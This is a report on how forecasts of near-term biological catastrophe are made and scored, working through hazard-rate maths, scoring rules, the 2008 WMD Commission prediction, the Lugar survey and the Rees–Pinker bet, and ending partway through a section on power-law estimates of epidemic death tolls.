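# Forecasting near-term biological catastrophe and the limits of trend-based threat models

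## What a forecast of a biological catastrophe says

A forecast of biological catastrophe estimates the probability of an epidemic far deadlier than ordinary outbreaks over a stated period. Governments use these forecasts when deciding how much to spend on preparedness, and AI developers have started to use them when deciding what safeguards a new model needs. The estimates are usually small and often cover only a few years, so a typical conclusion is that a catastrophe is "unlikely in the next three years". People have to plan further ahead than that, so they need to know when a three-year forecast tells them anything about the next ten years.

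If the annual risk of a biological catastrophe is constant, a three-year forecast is nearly all we need to estimate the ten-year risk, which is a little over three times the three-year risk. If the annual risk is rising, the three-year forecast helps very little. In either case, the first three years will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, so they will look the same.

### Event, size, cause and horizon

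To check a forecast afterwards, a reader must know what counts as the event, how large it must be, what must have caused it, and the period in which it must happen, which forecasters call the horizon. *Estimating public health risks of infectious disease events* describes a Canadian method for rapid risk assessment that calls for a clear definition of the adverse event, because the overall likelihood applies only to that event.

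The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey with all four parts. It asked for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's baseline answer was 0.3%, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put the present chance of an epidemic from a "lone wolf" attack at 0.15% a year. He counted only individuals and groups of up to five people, excluded states and accidents, and set the threshold at 10,000 deaths within three years. The lower threshold raises his probability and the narrower range of causes reduces it, so we can't conclude from the two figures that Righetti is half as worried as the experts.

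This report focuses on two sizes of event. It defines a large epidemic as one that kills more than 100,000 people, and a civilisation-scale event as one that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years.

The cause of an epidemic matters to a forecast because it determines what evidence is available. There have been many natural epidemics, in which a pathogen reaches people without human design or a laboratory mistake. Accidental outbreaks, in which a pathogen escapes from a laboratory or production plant, are rarer. Righetti's examples include the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union and possibly the 1977 influenza. Deliberate outbreaks are rarer still, though *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* notes that Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War. Righetti does not count the 2001 anthrax letters, which were also deliberate,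 because they caused no epidemic.

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, and the reference class is the set of past cases counted to get it. For natural epidemics, people disagree about which centuries and diseases to include. For attacks, there may be no usable reference class. In *Rare Events* (2009), JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, asked whether the few small bioterror incidents on record could predict a large one, and how anyone would know that small and large attacks come from the same probability distribution. It proposed collecting data on hoaxes, failed attempts and statements of intent, which might connect the two, but it did not produce a base rate. Even a good count might not predict future attacks, because future attackers need not resemble past ones, a concern raised in *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure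 Resilience*.

### From a yearly rate to a ten-year risk

The hazard rate, written λ(t), is the chance of the event per year at time t, given that it has not yet happened. To get from there to the risk over a whole horizon T, cut the horizon into short slices of length dt. The chance of getting through one slice without the event is 1 − λ(t)dt. Multiply the slices together, let them shrink, and the chance of getting through all of them becomes an exponential. The risk is whatever remains:

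$$P(T) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

The integral is the accumulated hazard, or the expected number of events if the event could repeat. JASON used the same formula to estimate the chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 somewhere in the world within a decade. From the sizes of past attacks, it estimated the expected number of such attacks at 0.0676, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.0676), or about 6.5%.

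Two hypothetical worlds start out identical, with a hazard of 0.3% a year. The hazard stays constant in one and doubles every two years in the other, where λ(t) = 0.003 × 2^(t/2).

| Horizon | Risk at a constant 0.3% a year | Risk if the rate doubles every two years | Yearly rate reached by then in the doubling case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 years | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
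| 5 years | 1.5% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 23.5% | 9.6% |

At three years, the forecasts for the two cases differ by less than one percentage point. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in any real estimate; Righetti's 90% range for his own baseline is 0.02% to 1.4% a year. Two people who held these views could compare their three-year forecasts and think they agreed, even though one of them thinks a catastrophe within ten years is about eight times as likely as the other does. In the doubling case, only about 6% of the decade's accumulated hazard falls in the first three years, and just over half falls in the last two.

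A three-year forecast is in effect an estimate of the current value of λ. Extending it to ten years requires a separate argument that λ will stay constant or change in a particular way. JASON's 6.5% rests on the argument that λ will stay constant, as JASON acknowledged. It warned against assuming that all future attacks will come from the same distribution as past ones, and gave terrorist use of a nuclear weapon as an example with no precedent.

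### How much of the hazard a trend covers

Nobody has measured λ for a human-caused epidemic, let alone observed it double. People have measured other things, such as the price of an input or an AI system's score on a test. A capability trendline plots such measurements over time and extends them forward. Whether the trendline is evidence about λ depends on the threat model, which is an account of who could cause the harm, what steps they would take, and what stops them now.

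For deliberate outbreaks it helps to split the hazard:

$$\lambda(t) = a(t) \times s(t) \times w(t)$$

Here a is the number of attempts per year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds technically, and w is the chance that a technical success spreads widely enough to reach the size in the forecast. For accidents, a is the number of mishaps per year and s is the chance that the agent escapes, since the laboratory already has it. Natural outbreaks have a separate hazard, and the hazards from different causes add up.

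Suppose, for illustration, that there is one attempt every two years, with a 3% chance of technical success and a 20% chance of wide spread. This gives 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.3% a year, the starting rate in the table. If better tools double s every two years while a and w stay fixed, after ten years s reaches 96% and λ reaches 9.6%, as in the doubling world. But s is a probability and can't exceed 100%, so the hazard can't rise above 10% a year unless more people try or outbreaks spread more easily. Extending the doubling for another four years would then overestimate the hazard by a factor of nearly four. A trend in s can also mislead early on. If a is close to zero because hardly anyone with the means wants to try, s can climb for years with little effect on λ.

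Righetti estimates a more detailed version of this, with six parameters, in one of the few published attempts to get from a capability test to an annual risk. He estimates today's values, then supposes that AI systems become good enough to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The number of people able to succeed rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. The probability rises less because most of the newly able people belong to groups that he judges much less likely to try than the specialists who could already succeed. He does assume that greater ability makes some people slightly more willing, so he doubles the share who would try in a given year among science graduates and people with no science degree. He keeps the chance that an attack "takes off" at 20% and the deaths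 if it does at 2.5 million.

In that scenario, the trendline changes s directly, changes a through a guess, and leaves w, the willingness parameter, unchanged. The assumption that w stays the same could be wrong. Righetti also considers a scenario in which AI helps people find more dangerous viruses, and expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 50,000. Willingness still looks like the weakest part of the model, because no laboratory test provides evidence about it. The older security literature reached a similar conclusion. JASON reports the common view that an attack needs intent, capability and opportunity together, so removing any one of them prevents it. A capability trendline tracks only capability. JASON also points out that human adversaries, unlike earthquakes, adapt to whatever defenders do.

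Researchers usually can't measure even s, so they substitute a proxy for the risk, such as a test score. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, does this explicitly. He treats risk as a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and calculates the probability by multiplying the chances of completing each successive step. For those chances he uses the accuracy scores of volunteers who wrote answers to planning questions with or without a chatbot, though he acknowledges that planning something and carrying it out are distinct abilities. The exercise shows how such a calculation works, but it would be worth little as an estimate, because a score of 6 out of 10 on a written answer does not mean a 60% chance of completing the step. On consequence, Walsh argues that the pathogen's properties alone don't determine how bad an outbreak gets. A more severe disease may provoke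 a stronger public response, which may reduce the toll. This is one more reason to doubt that a trend in technical ability translates directly into w.

### Keeping score when nothing happens

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and over many days whether they are calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events they rate at 10% happens. Scoring rules measure calibration and also reward sharpness, which means giving probabilities close to 0 or 1 when the evidence supports it.

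Two rules dominate. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = (f - o)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Both rules are "proper", which means that on average nobody can beat a forecaster who states the true probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives short proofs for both and shows how differently they treat small probabilities. In its example, the true probability is 0.001, close to what seismologists had estimated for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in Italy in the days before one struck. On average, the Brier score then ranks a forecast of zero above every forecast higher than 0.002.

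Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, sees this as a reason to abandon the Brier score. If something happens one time in ten, he argues, a forecast of one in four is decent and a forecast of zero is a disaster, yet the Brier score gives the forecast of zero a better score on average. The log score uses ratios instead of differences, and a forecaster who said zero gets minus infinity the first time the event occurs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) prefers it for forecasts of drought in Britain. The log score also seems the better choice for catastrophes. The survey's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when the experts supposed certain AI capabilities, and a planner cares about that fivefold increase more than the difference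 of 1.2 percentage points.

But Jewson's argument against the zero forecast works only if the sample contains at least one event, a limitation he does not discuss. Until an event occurs, both the log score and the Brier score rank the zero forecast first and the next lowest forecast second. If today's forecasts of a large human-caused epidemic are scored after three years without one, the lowest forecast will rank first under either rule.

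Seismologists divide a region into cells a tenth of a degree across and forecast each one, so a single five-year experiment yields many outcomes. Even then, Serafini and colleagues recommend confidence intervals on the difference between two forecasts' scores, partly because the data are sometimes insufficient to tell the forecasts apart. Forecasts of global epidemics treat the whole planet as one unit, so they yield only one outcome a year.

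The same shortage rules out the usual correction for biased forecasts. Han and Budescu (2022) note in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, which is some reason to suspect that a figure like 0.3% is too high. Their method stretches or compresses the stated probabilities by an amount estimated from past results, and they applied it to 14,117 economic forecasts with known outcomes. For human-caused epidemics, there are too few past outcomes to tell whether the correction should be a factor of two or a factor of fifty.

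How long would one have to wait? Take 0.3% and 1.5% a year as rival hypotheses. A year without the event has probability 0.997 on the lower rate and 0.985 on the higher, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Ten quiet years multiply them by 1.13. For 10-to-1 evidence one needs the n that solves

$$\left(\frac{0.997}{0.985}\right)^n = 10$$

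and n comes to about 190 years. A single event pushes the odds the other way by 0.015/0.003, which is only fivefold, though that is enough to cancel some 130 years of quiet. Nor could anyone count on getting the 190 years. If the true rate is 0.3%, there is still a 43% chance that at least one event interrupts them, and no one believes that the hazard would hold still for two centuries in the first place.

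The historical record puts only a loose upper limit on the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic. Suppose there were none in the last 80 years, although the 1977 influenza makes this debatable. The highest constant annual rate p that can't be excluded at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^80 = 0.05, which gives about 3.7%. The record is compatible with any rate up to that, including 0.3% and 1.5%.

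A footnote in JASON's study gives a classical rule for making a best guess instead of setting an upper limit. After N trials without a surprise, and with no other information, the chance of no surprise on the next is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Eighty years without such an epidemic then put next year's risk at 1 in 82, or 1.2%. But the same rule gives a risk of 1 in 5 after three years without one and 1 in 2 before any observation at all, which nobody would accept for an epidemic of this size. Most of the 1.2% comes from the assumption that the risk starts at 1 in 2.

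The doubling world is no easier to detect. Its forecaster expects three quiet years with 98.4% probability and the constant world's forecaster expects them with 99.1%, so both learn almost nothing from three quiet years. A quiet decade moves the odds towards the constant rate by a factor of about 1.27. Someone who began with equal odds on a 3% and a 23.5% risk of catastrophe over the decade would end it with 56% on the 3% risk and 44% on the other.

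Because waiting for outcomes would reveal so little, people rely on forecasters' records on other questions. Righetti had his model reviewed by six subject experts and five superforecasters, generalists who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year for the present risk and 0.6% with the AI coaching, close to his own 0.15% and 1%. This agreement is some evidence that his reasoning isn't eccentric, but it can't show that the numbers are calibrated, because the reviewers were responding to his analysis and had no more outcomes to go on than he did.

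JASON wrote that validating predictive models of events that have not occurred is "simply not possible", and it advised researchers to work on smaller, well-defined pieces of the problem that they can test. A randomised trial has since tested one such piece, whether AI systems improve people's laboratory skills. Most of the forecasters who saw its results slightly lowered their forecasts for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

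## Two dated predictions: the 2008 commission and the Rees–Pinker bet

The deadlines for two well-known forecasts of biological disaster have passed. In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress said terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013. In 2017, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, that bioterrorism or biological error would cause a million casualties in an event starting by the end of 2020. The first deadline passed without such an attack. By the second, Covid-19 had killed well over a million people, and the two men could not tell who had won.

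### "More likely than not"

The Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, warned that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", an attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 was "more likely than not" (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). The commission also considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. Less than a month later, Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, publicly endorsed the assessment.

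The WMD Commission restated its grounds in *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), a report card on the government's progress. It said it had direct evidence that terrorists were trying to get such weapons. The weapons suited their tactics because a small group could do harm disproportionate to its strength. Al-Qaeda had global reach and enough organisation to obtain and use them, and the opportunity was growing "exponentially" as nuclear material and biotechnology spread. According to Discover's *Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says*, the commission knew that terrorist groups still lacked the skill to make weapons out of pathogens, but thought they could easily close the gap by finding scientists willing to share or sell their know-how.

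Someone could accept all of this and still put the chance of an attack at 5%. The commission's grounds suggest that the risk was real and perhaps rising, but they don't say how high it was. To see what the forecast required, suppose the chance of an attack was the same every year, p, and came to 50% over five years:

$$1 - (1-p)^5 = 0.5, \qquad p = 1 - 0.5^{1/5} \approx 0.13$$

"More likely than not" implies a probability of at least 13% a year. That would take one serious attempt a year with a 13% chance of success, or one every two years with a 26% chance. The commission's four grounds include no estimate of how often groups would try or how likely they would be to succeed.

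The forecast also claimed less about biology than some readers thought. The commission said that an attack with *some* weapon of mass destruction was likely, and that a biological attack was likelier than a nuclear one. *Discover* reported that a major biological attack was likely within five years. If biological and nuclear attacks were the only possibilities and their combined probability was just over 50%, the probability of a biological attack could have been as low as just over 25%, or about 6% a year. It could have been lower still if chemical and radiological weapons were included.

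### What experts had told Senator Lugar

Three years earlier Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had asked experts to give their forecasts as percentages. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported answers from 85 of the 132 people he had approached. He had chosen people whose opinions he valued, and he warned that this was not a scientific poll. He described their experience as being in fields such as non-proliferation, diplomacy, military affairs, arms inspection and intelligence, and did not mention biology or medicine. Nearly four-fifths of the respondents thought their own country spent too little on non-proliferation, and none thought it spent too much.

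The median expert put the chance of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" at 10% over the next five years and 20% over the next ten. The means were higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because a minority gave very high answers. Four people put the ten-year risk at 97% or more, and three put it below 4%.

Lugar concluded that the possibility of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "real and increasing over time". The medians don't show an increase in yearly risk. Even a constant yearly risk adds up to more over ten years than over five, so the ten-year median would indicate an increase only if it were higher than a constant rate would produce.

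| Type of attack | Median for 5 years | Median for 10 years | 10-year risk if the 5-year rate stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| Biological | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| Chemical | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| Radiological | 25% | 40% | 44% |

The median answers for nuclear and biological attacks fit a constant risk of about 2% a year almost exactly. Taken literally, the answers for chemical attacks put all the risk in the first five years and none in the next five. Probably no one believed that. It shows how loosely people handle probabilities over different time horizons, and is a reason not to read much into small differences between the medians.

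Lugar also suggested that the risk of at least one such attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the survey for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and could not work out where these figures came from. Lugar's staff may have compounded the medians, which would give 48% and 67% if the four risks were independent. Lugar pointed out that they aren't, which may be why he wrote "as high as".

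Booker and colleagues noticed a cluster of answers between 50% and 59%. Across all eight questions about attacks, that band held 12.3% of the answers, against 4.5% in the band below and 3.7% in the band above. They suspect that many people simply wrote 50%. Some of them may have meant "I don't know", in which case averaging their answers with everyone else's treats a lack of knowledge as a high estimate of risk.

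None of the attacks in the survey had happened by the time of the review. Booker and colleagues judged the experts' predictive ability to be poor, partly because so few had given answers at or near zero. This judgment is too harsh, because someone who gives an attack a 20% chance expects it not to happen four times out of five, and a decade without one is consistent with that forecast. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, contains a similar mistake, the assumption that 2010 would have to be gruesome for Lugar's five-year figures to be valid.

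A fairer way to judge the survey is by the probability it gave to the quiet decade that followed. The median expert put the chance of ten years without a biological attack at 80%. Compared with a sceptic who was certain that no attack would happen, the quiet decade favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.25. The result is worse for the survey when all four questions are combined. If the risks were independent, the median answers implied a 33% chance of a decade with no attack of any kind, and the mean answers implied 20%. The quiet decade then favours the sceptic by three to one or five to one, which is enough to suspect that the group's estimates were too high.

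Later writers mostly dropped Lugar's caution. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), in an online appendix on how other documents used the survey, reproduces a passage on the costs and benefits of defence that cites a 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack "on the United States" within a decade, although Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world. The passage also discusses how much defensive spending the estimates would justify, so the error could have been expensive.

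### How 2013 ended

Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, checked the commission's forecast a few days after its deadline. He directed the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center, so he had no professional reason to play down the subject. He found no terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction anywhere in the world. The only biological incidents in the period were numerous hoaxes with harmless white powder and a few abortive attempts to use ricin, a poison.

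Mauroni reached this verdict by setting aside the FBI's definition of a weapon of mass destruction, which includes explosives and any amount of chemical, biological or radiological material. An ordinary bombing would have fulfilled the forecast under that definition. His narrower reading is surely closer to what the commission meant, but he had to supply it himself.

The forecast applied only if the world failed to act, so a defender of the commission could reply that perhaps it did act. The commission's own report card makes this hard to argue, at least for the first fourteen months. In January 2010 Graham and Talent wrote that the risk had "continued to grow", and they gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. They credited it with some progress on preventing attacks, though, and praised President Obama's work on nuclear security. They also acknowledged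 that "fortuitous circumstances" might reduce the risk.

The prediction could be excused in so many ways that it is hard to say what would have counted as a miss. The commission could have avoided this by giving two probabilities, one if governments carried out most of the 49 actions in its 13 recommendations by a certain date, and another if they didn't. Each would have been a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if a stated condition is met, and after the date everyone would have known which one to score.

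Another defence is that prevention worked. Mauroni doubted that sound policy explained the absence of attacks. He wrote that the campaign against al-Qaeda might have disrupted other groups' plans too, or that the groups might never have been very interested or capable. If counterterrorism was suppressing a 13% annual risk of attack, investigators should have found some serious, partly completed projects. If few groups were interested, investigators should have found little besides hoaxes and amateurs, which is closer to what Mauroni describes. Governments don't publish every plot they disrupt, so the public record can't settle which explanation is right.

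The absence of an attack can't settle whether prevention worked, either. Suppose prevention had halved the yearly rate from the start. The chance of five years without an attack would then have been about 71% instead of 50%, so observing no attack should raise the odds that prevention worked by a factor of only 1.4.

The best defence of the commission's forecast is that one miss at 50% is weak evidence against it. A forecaster who thought an attack almost impossible would have given five years without one a probability near 100%, while the commission gave it 50%, so the outcome is 2-to-1 evidence against the commission. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should still have given the commission's view a one-in-three chance at the end of 2013.

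In their review, Booker and colleagues found no such attack up to 2024, more than fifteen years after the forecast. At a constant risk of 13% a year, the chance of fifteen years without an attack is one in eight. This long absence counts more heavily against the commission's reasoning than the missed deadline does. The commission made no forecast beyond 2013, but it believed that opportunity was growing exponentially. On that reasoning, the yearly risk should have kept rising after 2013 unless terrorists had become less willing or defences had improved.

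### Who had tried, and what they managed

The commission assumed that the danger would grow as biotechnology spread. The few real attempts at biological terrorism suggest that people with the skill to kill on a large scale rarely wanted to, and that the most motivated attackers lacked that skill.

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill in Oregon, hoping to keep voters away from a county election. Nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with much larger ambitions, had money, premises and trained scientists. It worked on biological agents from 1990 to 1994 but, Mauroni notes, failed to develop any. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used sarin, a chemical nerve agent. Al-Qaeda's attempt to produce biological agents is usually ranked with Aum's as the most serious by a non-state group, and it led to no attack.

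The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, working alone, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, he had professional skill and access that Aum lacked. Yet some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that he may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

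The commission's answer was that a group like Aum could recruit a scientist with the right training, which would bring motive and ability together. That is possible, but Aum had recruited scientists, and they had failed. Scientific education doesn't guarantee tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and can't easily pass on in writing. And having more trained biologists doesn't necessarily mean that more of them are willing to help a terrorist group. There are too few cases to measure how rare the combination of motive and ability is, but the commission's forecast depended on it being fairly common.

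The same few cases show how much the commission's forecast depended on what counts as an attack. The Oregon poisonings, the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters make three attacks with unconventional weapons in the thirty years to the end of 2008. That is a rate of about 10% a year, or a 39% chance of at least one more within five years. Under this loose definition, "more likely than not" was only slightly above the base rate. But the report card describes an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". No terrorist had ever carried out a biological or chemical attack on that scale, so past attacks did not support putting its chance at 50%.

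### Rees's bet with Pinker

Rees made his prediction before the commission did. *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* (Hennessy) quotes Rees's book *Our Final Hour*, in which he staked a thousand dollars that by 2020 an instance of "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people. In 2017, Pinker accepted a $400 version of the bet that counted casualties instead of deaths. According to *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together, a single event had to cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before 2021. The winnings would go to charity.

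Rees based his prediction on capability. He wrote on Long Bets, the website that hosted the wager, that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster. He worried about both organised terrorists and "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who design computer viruses. He argued that governments could not enforce rules on biotechnology everywhere, just as they could not with drug laws. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack.

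This argument is appealing because if enough people are able to do something, it seems likely to happen even if only a tiny fraction of them would do it. Suppose Rees thought in 2002 that his prediction had an even chance of coming true over the next 18 years, which is 3.8% a year at a constant rate. If a million people were able to cause a catastrophe, each would need about a 1 in 26 million chance of doing so each year for deliberate attacks alone to produce that rate. If only 5,000 people were able, each would need about a 1 in 130,000 chance. Rees's "thousands" and "millions" therefore require very different assumptions about people's willingness to attack, which he didn't estimate.

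Pinker started from motive and past frequency. He wrote that an unprecedented kind of event has the odds "stacked against it", and that known bioterrorism had killed five people in total. He argued that if many people wanted senseless destruction, cities would be bombed every day. The few who do want it would also need the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to carry out a complicated project, and such projects tend to go wrong. He added that pessimists get attention they haven't earned because audiences see them as serious and responsible. That may explain why gloomy forecasts are popular, but it doesn't show whether Rees's was wrong.

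Righetti's later estimates suggest that Rees was right about how widely the ability would spread and that Pinker was right to expect few attacks from it. Righetti thought 89,000 people could already succeed, which is well within Rees's range, but his baseline risk works out at only about one epidemic a year for every 59 million people with that ability.

Pinker's point about scarce motive doesn't apply, however, to the other half of the bet, laboratory accidents. An accident requires only risky work and a lapse in safety, and the number of accidents may well grow with the number of laboratories even if everyone in them means well. Pinker's only argument against a catastrophic accident was from past frequency. His example was the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, which killed 66 people, far short of a million.

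The two men disagreed less about severity. Pinker accepted that wars and pandemics follow a distribution with a "thick tail", in which extreme events are unlikely but not astronomically so. Rees stressed that these rare events dominate the total harm, and that one disaster can erase years of steady gains. Their bet couldn't test this, because a yes-or-no wager over a few years pays the same whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 40%. Someone could lose such a bet nearly every time and still be right that the danger deserved far more money and attention.

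For the same reason, the bet is weak evidence of what either man believed. Since the stakes were even, Pinker would have expected to win at any probability below 50%. He also benefited from the delay before he accepted. If the risk were constant and came to 50% over 18 years, it would be only 14% over the last four. Unless the danger had grown a great deal since 2002, a fair bet in 2017 would have required Pinker to stake about six times as much as Rees.

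### Waiting for an answer on Covid-19

Under the Long Bets terms, the bettors would use the highest casualty figure given by any of three health bodies, ideally including people who needed hospital treatment but leaving out indirect deaths. Counting turned out to be the easy part, because the pandemic passed the threshold on deaths alone. Ridley, a science writer who knows both men and favours the laboratory explanation, points out that Covid-19 caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December.

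The terms were much less specific about cause. They excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker says he wouldn't have taken the bet otherwise, but they didn't specify who would decide whether a pandemic was natural or how to settle the bet if nobody knew. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped to people from an animal, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed at once that they couldn't rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and postponed the decision. By June they were warning that the bet might never be settled, because the science was uncertain and the Chinese authorities were not open about what they knew.

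Rees and Pinker agreed on new terms in 2022. According to Ridley, they would settle the bet by the end of 2024, and Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 had by then stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they took this criterion from Metaculus, a forecasting website, to replace terms that had proved "too-vague-to-settle".

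This made the bet decidable, but the question was now whether certain agencies would commit themselves, rather than where the virus came from. In December 2024, Ridley went through the list of agencies and predicted that Pinker would win through "bureaucratic inertia". The agencies of several countries had expressed no view, Public Health England no longer existed, and he did not expect the Chinese agency or the World Health Organization to endorse a leak.

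Neither bettor thought the criterion was a very reliable test of what had happened. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker was uncertain but put the probability of a leak at 0.6, so by his own estimate he had probably lost on the facts, though he was on course to win the bet. In his letter to *The Spectator* that month he already referred to "my winning the bet", but added that this did not resolve the scientific question. Neither man appears to have announced a formal settlement since.

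The agencies' silence is weak evidence about the origin. Suppose there was a 10% chance that two of them would endorse a leak by the deadline if one had happened, and a 1% chance if it hadn't. The probability of their silence would then be 90% with a leak and 99% without one, so it should shift the odds towards a natural origin by a factor of only 1.1.

Other official bodies are divided on the cause. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that argues for a laboratory origin, quotes a US National Intelligence Council memo of 17 January 2025 in which the CIA (with low confidence) joined the Department of Energy (low) and the FBI (moderate) in judging a research-related incident more likely. Four other agencies and the council itself still thought natural contact with an animal more likely.

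The White House has since adopted the laboratory explanation on its website. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا*, an Arabic-language report from August 2026, notes that the page contains no new scientific study and mostly repeats the conclusions of a House subcommittee from December 2024. The World Health Organization has said that a Wuhan market played an important part in spreading the virus, but has not been able to show that the first human infection happened there.

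Rees would probably have won if he and Pinker had chosen two US intelligence agencies as judges instead of two public health agencies. The FBI had leaned towards a laboratory origin for the virus since 2021, and the Department of Energy had come to the same view before the end of 2024. When a forecast depends on a disputed cause, the choice of judge can matter more than the event, so forecasters need to make that choice before they know which way each judge leans. They also need a rule for when the judges stay silent or disagree, such as cancelling the bet or paying out in proportion to an agreed probability.

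Some observers wanted the bet to decide a larger argument. A commentator in UnHerd wrote in 2021 that if a "bioerror" had caused Covid-19, it would be wise to listen more to people like Rees and less to Pinker. A confirmed accident would be important evidence, because it would show that laboratory work can cause a pandemic that kills millions. But it would support only part of Rees's argument. He had also warned of loners and terrorists with new powers, whereas a leak from a state research institute would involve professional scientists who meant no harm. It would be a good reason to raise estimates of the risk from accidents, but very little reason to do so for lone attackers.

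## From past epidemics to deaths on a civilisation scale

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) count about 3.5 million deaths in the first 72 weeks of Covid-19. A civilisation-scale event would have to kill more than 200 times as many people. No human-caused epidemic has come near that size, so forecasters have to estimate its probability by extrapolating from smaller events. Such estimates can differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, even within a single article on extinction from engineered pandemics.

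### How quickly large events become rare

Many extrapolations assume a power law. Take all the events that reach some minimum size x₀. Under a power law, the share of them that exceed a larger size x is

$$P(\text{size} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Each tenfold increase in size makes an event about three times rarer if α is 0.5, and ten times rarer if α is 1. This ratio is the same at every scale, so frequency falls by the same factor from 100 million deaths to a billion as from 1,000 to 10,000. When α is this low, the distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme events are rare but so large that they account for most of the total harm. Terrorism seems to follow this pattern. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused the vast majority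 of US deaths from terrorism.

Suppose the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is 0.3% a year, the surveyed experts' baseline. A billion deaths is 10,000 times as many. If the tail exponent α is 0.5, one in 100 of these epidemics would pass a billion deaths, which gives a risk of 0.003% a year. If α is 1, only one in 10,000 would, which gives 0.00003% a year. Two forecasters who agree about the risk of a large epidemic could therefore differ a hundredfold about the risk of a billion deaths if one uses an α of 0.5 and the other uses 1.

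They would also disagree about the expected number of deaths. Suppose an epidemic kills everyone whenever the formula produces a toll above eight billion. With α at 0.5, the average large epidemic would kill about 56 million people, and the 1% of epidemics that pass a billion deaths would account for more than four-fifths of the total. With α at 1, the average would be 1.2 million.

### Estimating the exponent from 72 epidemics

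Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, measured how fat the tail is using estimated death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death alone, at 137.5 million, accounts for nearly 40% of all the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of the 72, and estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, whose inverse, α, is about 0.62.

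A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite mean. However many epidemics we observe, the average toll never settles on a fixed value, because eventually an epidemic is large enough to shift it.

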